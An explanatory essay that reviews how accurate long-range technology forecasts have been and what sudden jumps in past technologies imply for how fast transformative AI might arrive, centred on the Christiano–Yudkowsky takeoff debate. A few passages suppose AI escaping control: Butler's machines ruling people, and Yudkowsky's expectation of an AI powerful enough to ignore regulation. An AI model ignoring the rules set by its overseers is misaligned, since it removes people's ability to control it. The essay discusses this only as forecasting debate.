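*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38 or 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. The error allowed for a successful forecast grows with the forecast's length, so a fixed margin can't explain the fall in accuracy.

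Of the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues examined, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when something would happen. Forecasts that drew on expert opinion were the most likely to describe events that happened. Experts may therefore be good at predicting whether a technology will arrive but poor at predicting when.

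The forecasts were about as likely to put an event too late as too early. This comparison presumably leaves out the worst false alarms, because a technology that never arrives has no arrival date. Forecasters may therefore still be too optimistic overall, as people often complain.

Carie Mullins, who co-wrote the paper, also led a larger study for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, considered 2,092 of them clear enough to assess, and checked 1,055 against later evidence. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a theoretical random guess. However, the team could not build a model that predicted a forecast's accuracy from its recorded attributes.

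### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti, two senior officials at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favorable conclusion. They collected 81 statements about land warfare in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, an army study and a military adventure novel. In 2018, ten army scientists judged whether each had come true. Most scores were 0 or 1, with partial credit for the rest, and the average was 0.76.

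Forecasts about sensing, communication and computing scored 0.87 on average, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. Kott and Perconti calculated that a difference this large would be unlikely by chance. They seem to have chosen this split after seeing the scores, which weakens the test, but Albright's panel had found a similar pattern in a separate list.

The success rate is 76% here but 14% for the long-range forecasts in Fye and colleagues' study, partly because the two studies defined success differently. Kott and Perconti accepted any system that anyone in any country had successfully tested, offered for sale or used experimentally by 2020, however early it arrived. The table applies both studies' rules to an imaginary 1990 forecast that a device would exist in 2010.

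| Device first works in | Fye and colleagues: within 30% of the horizon | Kott and Perconti: by the target year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1999 | Miss (too early) | Hit |
| 2009 | Hit | Hit |
| 2014 | Hit | Miss (too late) |
| 2025 | Miss (too late) | Miss (too late) |

Some of the 81 statements were also easy. One was that a mortar round would be precision-guided, but Sweden had already put such a round into service in the mid-1990s. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge, which probably raised the score. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "X may be possible if research succeeds" became "X will be available", which probably lowered it.

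The largest share of the statements came from Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution. His book *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare* (2000) sorted 29 kinds of technology by how fast he expected them to improve by 2020. He expected revolutionary progress only in computer hardware and software, and modest progress in most vehicles and weapons. When he reviewed the book in 2018, he concluded that he had been largely right. He was judging his own forecasts, but Kott and Perconti's figures show the same contrast between computing and physical equipment.

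O'Hanlon argued against people who expected a revolution in warfare, and some of his forecasts were about what would not happen. For example, he wrote that laser weapons would not be available on ground vehicles or aircraft by 2020. Two other forecasters on Kott and Perconti's list expected combat aircraft to be able to shoot down other aircraft with lasers, so they and O'Hanlon could not all be fully right. Scepticism like his prevents false alarms, but a forecaster who doubts everything will also miss the few technologies that matter.

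Kott and Perconti did not count such misses. They call this perhaps their study's most serious limitation, since a country that fails to anticipate an enemy's new weapon could suffer a catastrophe. Their average of 0.76 is also not evidence for Christiano's claim, because their list of 81 predictions leaves out any important technologies that nobody predicted.

Some forecasters underestimated the success of mobile phones. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who has studied the history of technology, writes in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that wireless telephony was among the technologies whose success surprised even some of their inventors and promoters. In the early 1980s the consultants McKinsey reportedly told AT&T to expect about 900,000 American mobile subscribers in 2000, but there were more than 100 million.

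### Why the scores are hard to interpret

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) asked how far people could trust forecasts of ten years or more. He looked at all three of these studies, commissioned a new one from Fye and colleagues, and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a computer that could beat anyone at chess but do nothing else would count. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody collected the right figures. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but researchers trying to verify it found one source that counted only people aged 15 and over and another with substantially different figures.

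Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result if they gave each a 50% chance but a terrible one if they gave each 90%. People also rarely recorded a simple alternative forecast for comparison, such as one made by extending the existing trend or polling educated people. Without one, we can't tell whether the forecasts were difficult or as easy as predicting that the world's population will stay above five billion.

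Muehlhauser also questions what a good score would prove. Forecasters had little reason to try hard, because most did not expect anyone to check their work. If one method did better than another, the studies could rarely show whether the method was the reason. Forecasts by past futurists may also differ too much from the ones a reader needs today.

These objections apply less to the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who asked experts for numerical forecasts of world politics and checked them later. But most of the results in his 2005 book were for forecasts of five years or less. In 2023 he and his colleagues reported on forecasts of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So long-range expertise is possible in some subjects, but neither of these two subjects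 involves predicting inventions.

The Forecasting Research Institute also avoided many of these problems in a tournament it ran in 2022. In 2025 it scored the forecasts that had come due. The participants had badly underestimated AI, giving it only a small chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The same participants had been too optimistic about how much the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would fall.

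### Are futurists any good?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation that published Muehlhauser's studies, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score several hundred predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Of the predictions that Arb could clearly judge, about 45% of Asimov's and Clarke's were correct, but only about a quarter of Heinlein's. In "The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine" (2022), Karnofsky argued that the results counted against the view that looking decades ahead is hopeless.

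Later that year, the programmer Dan Luu wrote that he thought Arb's scoring was too generous, and he graded a different group of futurists himself. Most did very badly. He gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%, and blamed Kurzweil's assumption that exponential trends would continue and his habit of "rounding up" facts in his own favour. Luu found better records among people who made cautious predictions or wrote about a field they knew first-hand.

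Measured accuracy depends heavily on who grades the predictions. Hines reports that Kurzweil claimed 78% of his predictions were exactly right and only 3% were wrong. Kurzweil and Luu may have chosen different predictions, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference between Kurzweil's 78% and Luu's 7%.

Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about what counts as a good score. Getting 45% right is impressive if an informed reader at the time would have given each prediction a 5% chance, but poor if the reader would have given most of them better than even odds. Arb tried to allow for this by rating each prediction's difficulty, but it had to do so decades later, knowing what had happened. The dispute matters less for false alarms, because even by Arb's scoring, more than half of the clear predictions by all three writers were wrong.

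### Measuring sudden progress

Records of performance add to scored forecasts by showing how fast technologies actually improved. According to War on the Rocks' *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, the performance of some weapons roughly follows a curve over long periods, closely enough to give forecasters a useful range for future performance.

AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity by calculating how many years the new progress would have taken at the old rate, then subtracting the years since the last record. Suppose a record had been rising by two units a year and reached 600 five years ago, and someone now sets a new record of 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so AI Impacts counts a jump of 95 years.

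The size of a jump depends on which earlier trend one expects to continue. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts estimates that this was a jump of about 400 years of progress if warships had been growing at a steady or exponential rate. But their size was following a steeper curve, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the jump is 11 to 13 years. AI Impacts therefore calls a jump "robust" only if it judges that the earlier trend was clear and that the new record obviously broke from it.

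AI Impacts picked 38 trends as likely to jump, and twelve of them had a robust jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events caused all of these jumps, because some events affected more than one trend.

Most progress was gradual even in these trends. Robust jumps of more than a century's progress made up 14% of a trend's total progress on average, and about one new record in 70 was such a jump. AI Impacts also gives a rate of about one jump per thousand years of each trend, but this is less informative because a few trends go back thousands of years and have very little early data.

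### Twelve jumps in fifty technologies

In an essay on 50 technologies, the forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere found big jumps in 12 of them: aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA.

Sempere guessed that a more thorough investigation would confirm only a third of the twelve as large and robust in AI Impacts' sense. That would lower the share from 24% to 8%, or four in 50, which he rounded to about 10%. He also thought AI Impacts' standard was too strict, because it excludes the steep fall in book prices after the invention of the printing press.

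Sempere then estimated that the first big jump came after an average of 88 years, leaving out printing and counting from 1750 or the start of each technology, whichever was later. This suggests a chance of roughly 1% a year for a technology that will have a jump at some point. If only about one technology in ten ever has a large and robust jump, the chance for a technology picked at random is about 0.1% a year. Both figures assume that the chance stays constant over a technology's life, which Sempere recognised might not be true.

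Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought 24% was a reasonable estimate of the share of fields that have a big jump at some point, but he questioned most of the twelve cases. He stressed that he knew little about most of these technologies. He generally thinks a sudden jump is unlikely when many people are already trying to improve something, because they have usually found the easy improvements. He expects jumps to be more common where few people have tried.

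Shah agreed that printing had jumped, and attributed this to a lack of earlier effort. By his rough estimate, copying manuscripts took about 25,000 person-years of labour a year when Gutenberg began printing, but hardly anyone was working on faster methods. He thought lack of effort might also explain the jump in car production, because cars had only just become commercially viable when Ford sped up their manufacture.

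Aviation, nuclear weapons, spaceflight and PCR each let people do something they could not do before. Shah accepted that such first appearances are abrupt, but thought their importance varied. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane did little that people cared about, while the first nuclear weapons had enormous effects. He also thought the jumps in nuclear weapons and spaceflight could have been predicted from the physics, though he allowed that this might be hindsight.

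He had a different objection to petroleum. Use of any better technology rises quickly as it replaces a worse one, so a jump in the amount of oil burned is weak evidence of a sudden improvement. It is more useful to ask whether heating a home or travelling a long distance suddenly became much cheaper or easier.

Shah replied that governments had put far more effort into radar during the war and got far more progress, as one would expect if progress is continuous. He thought radio had improved through a rapid series of innovations. Sempere's transistor example was the MOSFET, the type now used in computer chips, but early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors. Another reader pointed out that the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew at almost the same rate before and after the MOSFET was invented in 1959.

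Shah found the cases of rockets and aluminium more persuasive. Counting printing and nuclear weapons, he seems to accept about four of the twelve as important jumps, the same number as in Sempere's discounted estimate. The agreement is partly luck, since neither studied the cases closely.

### Jumps without impact or surprise

A technical measure can jump without surprising anyone or suddenly affecting people's lives. The table shows this for the ten events that AI Impacts found had produced robust jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate.

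| Event | Who knew of the attempt | Early effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | No record survives | Taller royal tombs |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | The public | Small, because it lost money |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | The public | Small, because it soon failed |
| Second Atlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | The public | Faster news and market prices |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | The German army | About 250 deaths, but little military value |
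| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | The public | Small |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | The public | Easier travel between New York and New Jersey |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Allied insiders and Soviet spies | A major effect on war and diplomacy |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Specialists and governments | A major effect within about three years |
| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | Physicists | No major effect so far |

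The atomic bomb is the only event on the list that clearly had an immediate major impact and surprised most outsiders. Five of the other nine were public projects, and newspapers followed most of them closely. The intercontinental missile quickly changed military strategy, but specialists had expected it for years.

A jump in some measure can have little effect because that measure does not matter much. The Paris Gun's shells rose about 25 times as high as the previous record that AI Impacts found. Grace suggests that engineers could have built such a gun earlier, but that nobody had wanted one. The gun was inaccurate, its barrel wore out quickly, and its shells carried little explosive, so its main purpose was to frighten Parisians. The *Great Eastern* broke the record for ship size, but its owners needed passengers and cargo and never filled its holds. The ship proved more useful for laying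 the telegraph cable of 1866.

A technology can also have a large impact without any jump in technical performance, as with shale gas and the cheap quadcopters that soldiers use in Ukraine. A search for such jumps would probably miss both, although governments most need to prepare for this kind of surprise.

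## What the record implies for sudden transformative AI

People were writing about machines that might overtake them before anyone had built an electronic computer, and some of the world's richest companies are now trying to build such machines. Whether transformative AI surprises people therefore depends on how well they predict its timing and speed, and on how they prepare.

### AI on the foresight scale

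The English writer Samuel Butler wrote in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863 that machines would eventually rule over people. The mathematician Alan Turing moved the idea from "imagined" to "argued" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A single computer with the right program can do the work of any other, and he saw no good reason why thinking should be an exception. He predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes of typed conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) found that questioners comparing OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with a real person picked the machine as the human 73% of the time. Computers did achieve what Turing predicted, about 25 years later than he expected.

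In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, argued that a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual tasks could design a better machine, because designing machines is an intellectual task. The better machine could then design one better still, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

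AI has been "planned" since at least 1956, when the Rockefeller Foundation paid for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on the year before, much of it for AI data centres. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher.

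AI therefore already passes Christiano's test for any major impact from about 2029 onwards, because many informed people today would find such an impact plausible. Nobody can yet grade AI as "dated". The forecasts run from a couple of years to more than a century, so some will probably look accurate whatever happens.

### The argument from history

In 2018, and again in online discussions with Yudkowsky and others in September 2021, Christiano argued that AI would have a slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would bring faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

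Christiano argued from two patterns he had noted in 2013. Valuable inventions take a lot of work, and they attract many people. Either pattern would make a sudden jump unlikely. On this view, the Wright brothers could work almost alone because the first aeroplane was worth so little. By the time aeroplanes mattered, an industry had grown up around them, and a single clever idea could no longer put anyone far ahead. Christiano expects AI to follow the same path.

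AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, looks like a counterexample, and Yudkowsky treats it as one. Christiano answered that earlier Go programs were mostly the work of individuals, so a big laboratory could make several years of progress at once by spending far more. Shulman had used much the same analysis to bet on AlphaGo before the match. Christiano and Shulman both concluded that such jumps should become rarer as AI attracts more money.

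Shah made a more modest argument. If one important technology in twenty has had an abrupt, large impact, someone who knows nothing else about a new technology should give it about a 5% chance of having one, and change that estimate only on specific evidence. He compared this to a claim that Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. You should doubt it at first, because most people have no such skeleton, but change your mind if you learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. Shah knew of no fact about AI that would justify a similar change.

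His 5% is a reasonable starting point, though perhaps a little low. Of the fourteen technologies with a rollout interval in the earlier comparison, only the atomic bomb had a major impact within a year of first working. Applying Laplace's rule to one case in fourteen gives 12.5%, but that set probably overrepresents surprises.

Robin Hanson's version concerns lumpiness, his term for how much of total progress comes in a few big steps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he points out that the most-cited papers receive only a small share of all citations, and that this pattern is much the same in every field. The best locomotives of each period also improved fairly smoothly, and the largest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement.

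Lumpiness determines how likely an early surprise is. In Hanson's example, AI is two centuries away on average. The table shows the chance that it arrives within five years if it needs one or more breakthroughs, made in sequence and at random times.

| Breakthroughs still needed | Average wait for each | Chance of AI within five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 years | 2.5% |
| 2 | 100 years | 0.12% |
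| 4 | 50 years | About 1 in 260,000 |

A sudden arrival is almost impossible if AI needs many small steps and we know how many remain. But if AI needed four breakthroughs and researchers had already made three without realising it, the chance of the last one coming within five years would be nearly 10%. Hanson thought experienced researchers could tell that they were not close, and he put human-level AI at least a century away. Few forecasters would now put it that far away.

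Hanson does expect a very fast change eventually. He estimates that the human economy doubled roughly every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth sped up about 250-fold at the first transition and 60-fold at the second. A third speed-up of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two transitions are very little data, and they don't show what would cause a third. But Hanson's view shows that someone can believe in gradual invention and still expect the economy to change at a speed that would overwhelm most governments.

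### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky's reply about dates, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), begins with a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Of the people sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argues that people hesitate because they fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works by making it socially acceptable to leave. He says no event will do this for AI, because experts will always be able to dispute what the latest advance means.

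He adds that even the people closest to a breakthrough often think it is decades away until shortly before it happens. His examples are Wilbur Wright's "fifty years" and Fermi's doubts about a chain reaction. He says Fermi later gave fifty years for nuclear power too, but admits he didn't keep the citation. Researchers judge how far off a breakthrough is by how hard the work feels with today's tools, and work at the frontier always feels hard. Outsiders are worse placed to judge, because the date depends on what the best-informed team knows, and outsiders have only average knowledge.

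A commenter on the essay explained why such errors need not be anyone's fault. If you roll a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, you should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the roll that shows the 1. You can know in advance that your final estimate will be far too high and still have no way to improve it.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of eminent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one chose Winograd schemas, which are sentences where only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to. Programs at the time got 50 to 60% right, and the panellist was confident they would not reach 80 or 90%. The forecast seems to have narrowly held. The best programs scored about 70% in early 2019 and around 90% later that year.

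The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because Wright and Fermi are famous for these remarks only because they soon proved themselves wrong, while pessimists who were right are rarely remembered. Fye and colleagues checked a larger set of forecasts and found that the predicted dates were too early about as often as too late. Insiders also became much better at dating a technology once they had a theory of it, as British physicists did with the atomic bomb by 1941. AI researchers can extend measured trends, but they have no equivalent of the critical mass calculation to work out how much more they need. Yudkowsky's pessimism about predicting dates therefore seems about right.

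Surveys of experts help little because their answers are inconsistent. In 2016, researchers at two leading AI conferences gave a median of 44 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but a second group, asked the nearly equivalent question of when machines could do every occupation, gave 121 years. One commenter suspected that the second group gave later dates because they had first answered questions about a series of easier jobs. Hanson cites this kind of inconsistency as a reason to distrust dates as near as fifty years, and Yudkowsky cites it as a sign that the respondents had no model of progress at all.

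### Is general intelligence like new physics?

In his other reply, Yudkowsky accepts that every invention has precursors, but argues that a machine with most of the parts need not have much of the effect. The Wright brothers, for example, built a powered aeroplane that worked, though no earlier, slower one had flown.

A tiny change in a design can make an enormous difference to its output. His best illustration is a nuclear reactor. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, a million neutrons shrink to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If the ratio is 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion.

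Both examples support Christiano as much as Yudkowsky. The 1903 Flyer was a sudden success at flying but useless for eleven years, and the first reactor produced half a watt. These examples show that a capability can appear abruptly, which Christiano doesn't dispute. The atomic bomb is a harder case for Christiano's view.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued that the record of all technologies is the wrong guide to the effect of the first machine that can do science as well as a person, because that effect depends on what such thinking can achieve. He imagined an alien announcing in 1800 that entirely new physics would one day allow a bomb able to destroy a city. The history of ships and buildings would tell you almost nothing about how powerful the bomb could be, because that depends on how it works. In the same way, he thought it irrelevant to AI that the first steam engine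 didn't take over the world.

Shah largely agreed about the bomb, since "entirely new physics" is the sort of specific evidence that should move someone away from 5%. He did not see an equivalent for transformative AI, which he expected to be much like existing AI but larger.

Nate Soares, who then ran the institute where Yudkowsky and Bensinger worked, explained the crux of the debate by comparing AI to aircraft. Christiano thinks AI has already had its Wright Flyer, the 2012 image-recognition program AlexNet, and that the field is now doing the kind of slow work that turned early airplanes into airliners. Yudkowsky thinks large insights are still missing, and that events will move quickly once someone finds them.

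Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from evolution. Human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees, yet humans built nuclear reactors, although nothing in their evolution had selected for that. He infers that there is a general kind of thinking that works almost everywhere once it is present. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, so simple improvements went unused for a long time. AI companies, he argued, are trying to make their products useful and will adopt such improvements as soon as they find them. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander found this reply persuasive enough to give the chimpanzee comparison little weight. He also reports that Christiano, the leading gradualist, put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

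Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, thought Bensinger dismissed history too quickly. Ngo said past cases might reveal similarities between fields that nobody yet understands, though he gave this little weight. He also argued that great leaps of insight have been rare, so people are more likely to reach general AI by a path that needs no such leap, if one exists. And past cases may show how forecasters go wrong, for example by exaggerating the difference between old and new technologies. Bensinger answered that you could learn more about the alien's bomb from even rough physics than from any of this. He is right about the bomb's power, but Ngo's point about insight still bears on which kind of AI people will build first.

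If Karnofsky gave Yudkowsky's jump more than a 5% chance because it depends on unknown facts about intelligence, he didn't see how to avoid doing the same for countless start-ups whose claims depend on unknown facts about materials or energy. As far as he knew, the investor Peter Thiel had backed many such companies and none had come close to its founders' vision. "It all depends on the physics" is also true of every failed invention. Bensinger therefore needs a reason to think general intelligence is special, and the human example is the only strong one he has.

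### The predictions of 2021, five years later

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky claimed credit for surprises without predicting them. They eventually made a bet, which Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both companies announced gold-level results that July. Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust him at least twice as much on this kind of question.

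The result supports Yudkowsky's view of the timing but not his expectation of sudden jumps. A Google system had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier, and OpenAI said it had used general-purpose techniques instead of building a model for the contest. Both facts are what one would expect if general AI grows out of existing systems.

Other forecasters have fared worse. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, was about 5% in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), it reached 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026. In a spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, using a demanding definition and assuming it comes this century. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert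 is substantially underestimating progress. This again supports Yudkowsky's view that informed people misjudge dates, and counts heavily against Hanson's forecast of a century.

Spending on AI supports Christiano's view. In 2021 he expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, which Yudkowsky said sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. The four companies plan to spend almost three quarters of a trillion dollars in 2026 alone, though not all of it on AI. Shulman predicted that the use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $89 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to Fortune.

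Christiano expected annual revenue from coding assistants to start below $10 million and double every year, which would bring it to less than $320 million after five years. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its coding product alone was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. Revenue grew much faster than Christiano expected, but it did so through a long series of improved products. Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised if coding assistants either stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two, so this outcome can't confirm his view.

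Shulman also said that Yudkowsky's view would be favoured if a single discovery much bigger than the transformer, the design behind today's language models, caused a huge kink in measured progress on programming or mathematics. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, a change that came at about the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering. This acceleration is much smaller than Shulman had in mind, so the evidence so far favours the view that AI advances by enlarging and refining what already exists.

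### Normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the whole debate is about the wrong stage, because a new method has no economic effect until someone builds a product on it, people adopt the product and organisations change how they work. They expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity. Although they call AI "normal", they think it could eventually matter as much as the Industrial Revolution.

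One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Benchmarks have the same weakness, because answering exam questions well doesn't show that a system can do a lawyer's job. Where mistakes have serious consequences, firms and regulators will also want long experience with a system before they trust it, and faster computers can't provide that experience.

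Surveys of firms fit this account. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) finds that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on profits is unchanged at 37%. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. AI is spreading faster than electric motors did, but this is far from a sudden transformation.

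Shulman had already given the best reply, which is that much of the economy, including software, warehouses, factories and finance, faces few legal barriers to automation, and that a licensed doctor or lawyer can pass on a machine's advice. He also expected AI to become better at managing its own introduction, which would make past delays a poor guide. For example, a sufficiently capable AI could at least draw up plans for redesigning a factory to use it, which an electric motor could not do.

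Yudkowsky expects slow adoption, so it does not refute him. He thinks regulation will hold back useful products, and world output will therefore grow as usual, until an AI is powerful enough to ignore the rules. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he would predict the survey figures. Those figures would count mainly against Christiano's predicted four-year doubling of world output if it were due by now, but he never claimed it was.

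*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) treats disagreements of this kind as mostly philosophical. It argues that "transformationalists" and sceptics differ over whether a machine can be intelligent at all, what period a forecast should cover, and what shape technological progress takes. It places the heavier burden of proof on the transformationalists, and warns that belief in an inevitable transformation pushes companies and countries to race for it. Crookes's forecast of a wheat famine is a mild precedent, because it drew money into the technology it predicted. But the paper goes too far if it implies that evidence can't help, since the bet on the Olympiad was about a measurable result and one side did better.

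### The case for an intelligence explosion

Good's argument is the strongest reason to think AI may not follow the record, because no earlier invention could itself invent. Yudkowsky raised this with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected chip power to keep doubling about every eighteen months even after machines surpassed people. If the engineers were minds running a million times as fast as human ones, eighteen months of thinking would take 47 seconds. Building and testing the chips would still take time, but Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect the old rate to continue.

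Christiano accepts that AI will eventually improve itself very fast, but he argues that before any AI is great at improving AI, some AI will be mediocre at it. At some point people and machines together will make progress twice as fast as people alone would. If AI then took twelve months to double its usefulness, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If that pattern continued, the doublings would never take more than 24 months in total, however many there were. Most of the change would come in the last few weeks, even though progress would never jump.

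A model by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, produces a similar result. In Alexander's summary, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Machines far better than people would follow within another year. Alexander compares this to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. Three years of visible warning would only just satisfy Christiano's test.

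*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and far surpassing people by about the end of that year. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. This counts against the scenario's dates, but the scenario, which many people thought absurd, was still closer to the trend than forecasts of stagnation were. That supports a fast but continuous takeoff.

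Measurements of how much AI speeds up research have given conflicting results. METR, a group that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. A follow-up in early 2026 suggested that the same programmers had become faster with AI, but METR considered the result unreliable because many people no longer wanted to work without AI.

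Anthropic says that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. Independent evidence is less dramatic. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Epoch's index has also kept rising at a roughly steady rate since late 2024. If AI were already making AI research several times faster, the index would probably show some sign of it.

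A rapid rise in AI's share of research could leave the overall pace of progress almost unchanged, even if AI did its share instantly, because people would still do the rest at their usual speed.

| Share of the work AI does | Research goes faster by a factor of |
| --- | --- |
| 26% | 1.35 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

If the share rose steadily, research would speed up slightly for most of that rise, then enormously towards the end. This favours Yudkowsky, because the most important change would come last, when there was least time to react. Christiano's side can reply that the table leaves out experiments, which need computing time however fast the researchers think. If experiments took up a tenth of the work and ran no faster, research could never speed up more than tenfold.
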